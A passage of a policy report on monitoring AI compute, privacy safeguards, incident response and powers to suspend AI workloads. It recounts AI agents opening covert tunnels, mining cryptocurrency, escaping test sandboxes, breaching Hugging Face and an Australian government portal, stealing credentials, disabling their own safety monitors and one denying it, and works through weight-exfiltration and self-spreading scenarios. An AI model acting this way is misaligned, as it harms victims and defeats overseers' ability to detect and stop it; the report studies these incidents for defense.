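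The EU's highest court has also ruled against laws that made telecom companies keep everyone's traffic and location records to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to require this temporarily when a country faces a serious threat to national security. A law requiring cloud providers to keep detailed telemetry on every customer could face a similar challenge if the telemetry identified individuals.

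### Comparing the safeguards

Each safeguard addresses only some of these harms:

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Users' data and trade secrets | May miss disguised work |
| Processing on site | Trade secrets | Outsiders have more trouble checking the result |
| Short retention | People and companies, from later misuse | Leaves less evidence for investigating old cases |
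| Yes-or-no reports | Trade secrets | An alarm comes without an explanation |
| Confidential computing | Prompts, code and weights | Does not hide power use; relies on the chip maker |
| Independent audit | Everyone, from misuse of the system | Usually finds abuse after it has happened |
| Court approval | Civil liberties | Takes time; weak if judges approve every request |

Monitoring can collect less data and still lose little accuracy, as Gargiulo and Kulp found when they sampled at a far lower rate. A verifier could build that lower rate into the sensor so that nobody could raise it later. Recordings at that rate might still reveal a model's architecture, so someone should test for this before relying on the lower rate to protect trade secrets.

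Keeping recordings only briefly need not weaken detection much. A monitor that used Kimpson and colleagues' running total of evidence could delete each recording after updating the total. Investigators would still need recordings to explain an alarm, so a sensor could keep the last 30 days of them in sealed storage on site and preserve them for longer only if an alarm occurred.

Records of who searched the data should be kept much longer. EFF complained that SMUD had kept few of its communications with police, so the residents' lawyers had to subpoena other agencies and sort through nearly 100,000 pages. An auditor with a complete log of requests could have noticed the falling threshold years earlier.

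Yes-or-no reports can reveal a lot if officials can keep changing the question. Suppose a company uses up to 100,000 accelerators for training and officials may ask whether the number is above any figure they choose. Ten answers would narrow it to a range of about 100. The rule should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often officials may ask them.

Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt data in memory and stop the machine's operator from reading it during use. Nvidia disables the H100's detailed performance counters in this mode because attackers could use them as a side channel. Disabling them protects tenants from a prying provider, but may also remove readings that a monitor could use. A verifier could use the same technology to analyze sensitive readings and release only the result, if both sides trusted the chip.

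Court approval is the best protection against a general power to monitor computing, because the other safeguards mostly limit what officials see after they have decided to look. The court would have to examine the evidence for each request, since a required statement offers little protection when nobody checks whether it is true, as Sacramento's preprinted form shows.

### Foreign control of the readings

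Governments also object if a foreign company or state controls the telemetry. Readings from every accelerator in a country could show when its military or intelligence agencies were training models, and a chip that can send data to its maker might also accept commands from it.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote kill switches. US lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location, which gave China a reason to worry about future chips even if the denial was true.

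European customers have related concerns about American cloud providers, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use legal orders to obtain data that providers control, even if it is stored abroad. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data held in the EU, and that data could include telemetry.

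A treaty could reduce these risks by having each country's own authority receive the readings, using sensors that both sides had examined. The other side would then need occasional inspections to check that the authority was honest. Without such an arrangement, governments might buy unmonitored chips from other suppliers, and monitoring would no longer cover the sites its designers most wanted to watch.

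### The case for monitoring and the case against

The best argument for monitoring is that a regulator without physical evidence must either trust developers or inspect their code, data and weights, which would expose far more. Monitoring could also be limited to a small group. The estimate based on 20.5 million H100-hours a year implies that fewer than 7,000 owners worldwide could meet the threshold for automatic reports.

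Even EFF has criticized AI companies for monitoring their own systems too little. In its November 2026 policy framework, EFF describes AI agents that breached outside websites over several months. It says the developers discovered most of the incidents long afterward because their monitoring was inadequate, and concludes that existing security practices would have been enough to prevent such incidents. This supports requiring companies to monitor their own agents, which is much less intrusive than government monitoring of every data center.

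The best argument against monitoring is that it is unlikely to stay limited to a few large companies. SMUD's threshold fell by 60% in nine years, and regulators would have a stronger reason to lower a compute threshold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. At 34% utilization, 100 H100s could train it in about 140 days, so a regulator that wanted to keep detecting such models would have to monitor universities and small companies. A later government could also use the same equipment to look for other computing it disliked.

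Monitoring is therefore easiest to justify at the largest sites and for a single purpose written into law. Legislators could require a public vote before any agency lowers the threshold or uses the readings for something else, and could make the authority to monitor expire unless they renew it. These limits would cause some delay in lowering the threshold when algorithms improve quickly, but they would prevent officials from quietly extending the search as SMUD did.

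## Investigating an alert and suspending a workload

An alert about unusual computing may have an ordinary cause, so someone has to find out what the machines are doing and who approved it. In a rare documented case, staff at the Chinese company Alibaba traced such an alert to an AI agent. Researchers there were training the agent, called ROME, to write and run software (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Let It Flow*).

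Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the team could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted outbound connection through which someone outside can send commands to the machine. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel. The team also found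 that the agent had diverted GPUs to mining. The agent's tasks required neither the tunnel nor the mining.

The paper doesn't give the date, duration, number of GPUs or amount mined, or explain who controlled the other end of the tunnel or how the team stopped the activity. Wang and colleagues rule out the task prompts as the cause and attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning, but they don't discuss whether other text the agent read, such as files in a code repository, could have suggested mining. The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but weaker evidence of why it did.

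The violations recurred over several runs, so training must have continued or restarted before the team knew the cause. The repeated violations gave the team more events to match against its logs, but each one was also a chance for the agent to do damage.

### From an alert to a decision

The ROME investigation covers the early part of a procedure that any provider or developer could follow:

1. Confirm the reading with a separate instrument, and check that the clocks agree. The ROME team could not have matched its logs if the firewall and the training system had recorded different times.
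2. Identify the account that started the job and the person responsible for it. An intruder or an agent may be using the account, so telephone a known contact instead of sending a message through it.
3. Compare the workload with what the owner, the contract and any applicable rule permit.
4. Preserve the evidence before anyone changes or restarts the machine.
5. Choose the least damaging action that would stop the suspected harm.
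6. Notify the customer, and anyone else whose service will suffer, of the action and the reason for it.
7. Let the customer appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and end the suspension on a fixed date unless the evidence justifies renewing it.

The third step requires a detailed record of permissions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers whether a list of permitted internet destinations would have exposed ROME's tunnel. The list could have exposed the tunnel if the agent had used a tool that recorded the destination. It would have missed a tunnel that the agent opened by typing a command directly into the operating system, and would not have covered the use of GPUs for mining.

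Such a list can also be too broad. The same paper describes OpenAI agents that passed messages between separate tasks through a software repository they were allowed to use. A rule allowing the agents to download from the repository but not write to it could have exposed the violation, provided the log recorded each operation.

In the fourth step, investigators should copy the logs, the list of running programs and, if possible, the contents of memory to a place that neither the account nor the agent can reach. US law lets government investigators require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then another 90, while they seek a court order.

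### Ways to stop a workload

Stopping a workload can mean anything from slowing a chip to switching off a rack:

| Action | Speed | Reversibility | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling the chips | Seconds | Complete | Slows any other work on those chips |
| Isolating the machine from the network | Seconds to minutes | Easy, but users have to reconnect | Cuts off everyone who uses the machine |
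| Pausing the job | Seconds to minutes | Easy on one machine; a large training run may crash | Stops anything that depends on the job |
| Revoking credentials | Minutes, but open sessions may last for hours | Easy, with new credentials | Breaks every program that uses them |
| Cutting power | Seconds | Poor, because unsaved work and evidence in memory disappear | Stops every job on the circuit |

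Throttling works well against a hidden training run, because the harm grows with the amount of computing. Throttling a few chips is often enough, since the others have to wait for them. But throttling does little against someone copying data out of the building, which takes hardly any computing. Isolation would stop the copying, and would also have closed ROME's tunnel.

Revoking credentials prevents the account from starting new jobs but may not affect one already running. A provider that suspects an account has been stolen would usually have to pause the job as well. Cutting power is a last resort for when an intruder controls the software that would carry out every other action.

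Even a pause can be expensive. If a training run on 10,000 accelerators saves its weights once an hour and a pause makes it crash, it loses half an hour of work on average. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the lost work costs $15,000, and each hour the machines sit idle afterward costs another $30,000.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers help with enforcement, including by disabling AI systems that nobody can control, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. A provider would then need a technical way to stop one customer's job without stopping other customers' jobs.

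### Two suspensions by Microsoft

A cloud provider can usually act without a court order, because its contracts typically let it suspend customers who break the terms of use or endanger its systems. Microsoft cut off services to two customers in 2025 and prepared very differently for each.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and hired an outside law firm to lead it. Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence that the customer had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's account.

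Microsoft informed the Israeli defense ministry and disabled specific subscriptions, but continued its cybersecurity work for the country. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reported this on September 25, seven weeks after the Guardian article. None of the sources reports that Microsoft later restored the subscriptions.

The case shows that a provider can gather enough evidence to suspend a customer without reading the customer's data. But the review depended partly on the newspaper's sources, who, as Brad Smith acknowledged, had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The publicity also gave the unit time to react. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have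 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article. An investigator who expects a customer to move data should preserve the relevant records before announcing anything.

The Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy had less warning. The EU sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara on Monday, July 28, according to Rediff (2025). The suspension was therefore a response to the sanctions listing, not to anything Nayara had done with its computers. Nayara said it came without notice, and employees lost their email and Teams, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). The company also complained that it could not reach its own data.

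Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over, directed Microsoft to address any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. Nayara called this a decision in its favor, but the court did not need to decide whether the suspension was lawful because the services had been restored.

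Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so a long outage could have affected many people besides Nayara. Nayara had to reduce refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The reduction therefore doesn't measure the harm from losing Microsoft's services.

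Nayara complained that Microsoft had relied on its own interpretation of the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services while discussing the matter with European officials, which suggests that the law did not clearly require a complete cutoff. A provider can be sure of a customer's identity and still be wrong about what a rule requires. A few days' notice would have let Nayara dispute Microsoft's interpretation before its staff lost access.

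### Orders from courts and governments

A court can order a provider to stop a workload it has refused to suspend, or to restore a service it wrongly cut off. US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The party that requested it generally has to post money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves unjustified. English courts usually require the requesting party to promise to pay such losses.

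These rules give applicants a reason to check their evidence. A provider that suspends a workload under its own contract risks less, because cloud contracts often cap its liability at roughly the fees the customer has recently paid. A hospital or refinery could lose far more than that in a day. A law that required providers to suspend workloads would therefore have to settle who pays for mistaken suspensions, for instance by compensating customers from public funds when a provider had followed an official order.

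No US agency appears to have a general power to halt an AI workload. The export rule of November 2026 can cut off some foreign-owned customers, since supplying them above a certain level now requires a license. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use this power against a foreign customer's cloud account, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company's own training run.

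### European powers over models and machines

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Its AI Office can request information, evaluate a model and demand changes, though the Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with companies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

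*Article 93* gives the European Commission the power closest to suspension. The Commission may request that a model's provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. The AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider first, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which a company can settle without a finding that it broke the law.

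These powers concern whether a company may offer a model on the European market. They do not let the Commission order a cloud provider to switch off a machine. A developer could withdraw a model from sale and keep running it internally, and a stolen copy could keep running because the request goes to the developer. Stopping one machine would leave the model on sale elsewhere. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk includes pausing an internal agent, but that interpretation appears untested.

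Two incidents from the summer of 2026 may provide the test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organizations. In both cases, the models had gotten out of test environments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of December 6, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during internal tests.

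Responsibility is also split within the EU. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that since July 27, 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including AI in regulated products listed in an annex to the Act, such as medical devices. An investigator may therefore need a different regulator for AI in a medical device than for a chatbot.

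### Proposals in the UK

British ministers have acknowledged the problem but still lack a specific power to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on September 7 that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, including in an incident reported by the government's AI Security Institute. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, including no powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment and no mandatory incident reporting.

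Parliament could fill some of these gaps through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, proposed letting the government shut down AI systems, and data centers too if they threatened national security. The government's own October amendment was narrower. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, with sanctions for refusal. It could apply to a developer anywhere in the world if, say, a British energy company relied on its model. Smith's article is an opinion piece that objects to how little time Parliament had to examine the clause.

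The House of Commons was still considering changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require technology providers to tell customers about more kinds of serious incident, which matters for the sixth step of the procedure.

Until Parliament acts, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers might use them to close a data center in a catastrophe, but such regulations are far too drastic for an unexplained job on a few servers.

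### An ambiguous alert

Most alerts will look more like the one in a July 2026 security ticket reproduced in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). A machine inside an organization had contacted an address in the format that the internet company Cloudflare uses for its tunnels. Companies use these tunnels to reach internal machines, and hackers use them to control machines they have broken into. The analysts could not tell which kind of use this was, so they asked the organization to confirm whether the traffic was authorized.

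Suppose a cloud provider gets a similar alert at 2 a.m. about a server with eight accelerators. The customer declared that the server runs only inference, but its telemetry now looks like training. The rack meter shows 8 kW instead of the usual 5, so the extra activity is real. The network log also confirms the tunnel.

The scheduler lists the job under an account that the customer's automated programs share, and nobody answers the emergency number. The provider has a request on file from last week, not yet approved, to fine-tune a model. An engineer may have started the job without waiting for approval, or an intruder may have taken over the account. The provider copies the logs and the list of running programs before deciding what to do.

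The provider can choose between actions the same way it decides whether to check an alarm, by weighing the further harm a stronger action would probably prevent against the further damage it would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an intruder, who could do $200,000 of harm by morning, and blocking the tunnel would prevent 90% of that harm at almost no cost. Pausing the server as well would prevent the remaining $20,000 of harm, an expected saving of $6,000. If the pause would cost the customer only $2,000 in delayed work, the provider should do both.

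The provider should then leave messages with every contact it has, explaining what it did, why, and how to get the service back. A colleague who took no part in the decision should review it in the morning. If the engineer calls to admit starting early, the provider can restore the service within minutes and treat the missing approval as a minor breach.

Suppose the same server also runs software that flags possible strokes on brain scans from a hospital's emergency department. Pausing the server would stop these warnings whether or not the alert was correct, and a delayed diagnosis could cost far more than $6,000. The provider should leave the server running, start the hospital's software on a clean machine, and pause the original only once the new machine is receiving the scans. Throttling would be a poor compromise because it would slow the stroke warnings too.

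Even blocking the tunnel could be dangerous, because the hospital might be using it to send the scans. The provider can't read the encrypted traffic to find out, so it should call the hospital before blocking anything. If the hospital does use the tunnel, the provider should leave it open and watch the traffic until the software has moved.

The choice is harder if large amounts of data are leaving the server, since they could be patients' records. The hospital's staff, unlike the provider, know whether they can read scans without the software for an hour, so the hospital should decide unless the danger to others is immediate. Before the software goes into use, the provider should get the phone number of someone at the hospital who can make that decision, even at 2 a.m.

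## Whether detection and response can be fast enough

A provider that knows whom to call at 2 a.m. has shortened one part of the delay between the start of an unauthorized workload and its end. The whole delay is

total = measurement + detection + review + authorization + action

Measurement is the time needed to collect enough readings, and detection is the time until those readings trigger an alarm. A person then reviews the alarm, someone with authority decides what to do, and staff or software carry out the decision.

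Two accounts from 2026 give unusually exact times for the human steps. An OpenAI technical report includes a chronology of the July breach of Hugging Face, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a government agency's response from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and detection at one chip | Kimpson's current probe | Median of 3 seconds |
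| Measurement and detection at a building's meter | Simulated training with the strongest disguise | 44% of runs within an hour, 87% within a day |
| Review and authorization in one company | OpenAI, from the alert of July 19 to the first shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Review after an outside warning | Services Australia, from OpenAI's email to a confirmed vulnerability | 5 days |
| Review and authorization with outside lawyers | Microsoft, from a newspaper report to a suspension | 7 weeks |
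| Action | Throttling or isolating a machine | Seconds to minutes |

Faster detectors make little difference when the later stages are this slow. Replacing a detector that takes an hour with one that takes three seconds shortens the total time by about 15% if the review takes as long as OpenAI's did in July, and by less than 1% if it takes five days.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, which they used to leave notes for one another and later to get onto the internet.

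OpenAI had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In this case the failure was in the review, since the tool had detected the activity. After the agents' activity crashed the package store on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times for this incident are in UTC). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

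On July 11 at 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, agents had administrative access to several of the company's clusters. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected it earlier that week, largely with its own AI. The company did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

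OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on July 19, almost eight days after that first command, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While staff investigated, the attack continued:

- By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of the machine underneath their container.
- At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account.
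- At 17:34, agents solved the test problem.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the tests.

Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all workloads using that family of models, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. Finding them all took OpenAI ten days, even though it owned the machines and knew which models it was looking for.

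A power meter or workload classifier would probably not have helped detect the agents' unauthorized actions, because the agents were running authorized inference on machines that OpenAI had assigned to them. The useful evidence was in network and account records.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian case was much slower, partly for a different reason. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this happened on June 18 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Information Age reports that it happened at 4–5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

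After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a review of old runs, during which it found the breach. It had documented the breach by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Albanese announced the breach on September 24.

The 83 days between the breach and the email therefore include a detection delay of up to 54 days, the only part that better sensors could have shortened, and a disclosure delay of at least 29 days.

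| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach began | July 11 | June 19, Australian time |
| Victim detected it | Earlier in the week of July 16 | After OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI detected it | July 20, after the alert of July 19 | By August 12 |
| Containment | OpenAI began stopping tests on July 19 and found the last model version on July 29 | Services Australia was securing the portal by September 14 |
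| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 |

The notification was inaccurate despite the extra month. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's later statement, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. It also describes activity at three other Australian public bodies, though OpenAI found no system compromise at one of them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have responded better. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported a further breach on October 2.

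### What an AI system could do in the meantime

The most urgent case is an AI system copying its own weights to an outside server. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights at two bytes each, which makes a file of 800 GB. A byte is eight bits, so the copy takes

*t* = 8 × 800/*B* = 6,400/*B* seconds

where *B* is the speed of the connection in gigabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second the copy takes less than 11 minutes, and at 1 gigabit it takes 1 hour 47 minutes. The 5 hours 34 minutes that OpenAI needed on July 19 would have been enough for 31 copies at the faster speed.

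Limiting outgoing traffic can be an inexpensive defense. By the same formula, the copy takes more than seven days at 10 megabits per second, which leaves time for a slow review. The limit has to cover the combined traffic from all machines, since an agent can split a file. During the July breach, agents encrypted a 16 MB archive and uploaded it in five pieces. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 MB, about a thousandth the size of the model in this example.

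A stolen copy also needs hardware to run on, and its weights alone would fill ten accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Stolen cloud credentials might give access to these, and the AI agents in the case Google described collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

Smaller models can spread more easily. The laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues reached an average of 20.4 machines in a week. If it had started from one machine and grown at a steady rate, the number of copies would have doubled about every 39 hours. Growth during a delay *D* is

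2^(*D*/*T*)

where *T* is the doubling time. A response within six hours would find 1.1 times as many copies as there were at the alarm, while a response after five days would find more than eight times as many. Growth on a real network could be much faster or slower.

Training a successor can take hours or months, depending on whether it is fine-tuned from an existing model or trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, which 100 H100s at 34% utilization would finish in about two hours. Training a new model with 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s roughly two to three months.

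### The argument that every alarm comes too late

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. A stronger argument holds that even a perfect detector would be too slow against an AI system that improves itself rapidly. It has five premises:

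1. AI systems will take over the work of improving AI.
2. Each improvement will speed up the next, until capability multiplies within days or hours.
3. People will still need hours or days to respond to an alarm.
4. The system will by then be able to copy itself elsewhere or disable its monitors, so that stopping the original workload achieves little.
5. Nothing it does before that point will give a recognizable warning.

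How much a delay in detection or response matters depends on how fast AI capability is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every three months, it grows by about 4% during a five-day delay. If it doubles every day, it grows 32-fold.

Even slow detection may be fast enough to catch a large training run, because such runs take a long time. A detector that needs a day uses only about 1% of a 90-day run, and even a review as slow as Microsoft's would end before the run did. This argument is good for hidden training runs that start from scratch, but much weaker if a system can improve through short fine-tuning runs, or through better tools and instructions that require no training.

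The July breach is evidence against the claim that there will be no warning, since OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. But as far as the published account shows, those agents weren't trying very hard to hide from their developer, and a more capable system might be harder to detect.

The claim about monitors has more support. On July 19, agents read secrets that included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. One of them then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were evading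 oversight or following instructions too zealously. Whatever the cause, an alarm may never sound if the monitored system can switch it off, which is a reason to keep at least one sensor, such as a rack meter or a network gateway, out of that system's reach.

The premise about slow human response is the easiest to make false, because an operator can set software to respond to an alarm before anyone has looked at it.

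### Pausing before a person has decided

Under OpenAI's new procedure, software reads the models' written reasoning and their actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

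If the same rule had covered the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging the monitoring on an incident it already understood.

An hour is still too long to stop the 11-minute copy, so software would have to act by itself. If it cut the connection three seconds after the copying began, less than 4 GB of the 800 GB would have left. A network alarm would have to trigger the cutoff, since a power sensor would not detect the copying.

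US lawmakers have proposed requiring some of these controls. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on July 23 that would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their AI systems. That ability alone does not determine who or what should trigger the throttling.

An automatic pause turns every false alarm into an outage. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate consistent with Kimpson's test of the current probe, 10,000 chips would produce nearly 700 false alarms a day, or about one every two minutes. If each one paused a shared training run, the run would make almost no progress.

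The facility test is a better trigger for stopping a whole site. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, it would wrongly pause a site about once every three years. If the pause crashed a run on 10,000 accelerators and staff took six hours to clear it, this would cost about $195,000 at the earlier prices. An operator might accept that cost, but the test is far too slow to stop a quick copy.

Automatic pauses could also stop many sites at once, including sites that run hospital software, because similar sites tend to have the same false alarms. Anyone who learned to imitate the signal that triggers a pause could shut down a competitor. Staff who had lost several runs to mistaken pauses might quietly disable the system.

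These risks depend on what the software does. Blocking new outside connections, new accounts and large uploads for half an hour would prevent much of the harm from an escaping model, while most training and inference continued. The operator could exempt connections that a hospital or other critical customer had registered in advance, though an intruder might then try to use them. The software could wait for a second, independent signal or a person's approval before pausing the workload itself.

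The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds within the half hour. If the block expires, a system can regain its connection by waiting. If the block continues, a false alarm on a holiday weekend could cut off legitimate users for days. Continuing the block is safer for a laboratory testing dangerous capabilities, because few outsiders depend on its tests. A commercial cloud provider would need someone on duty to respond.
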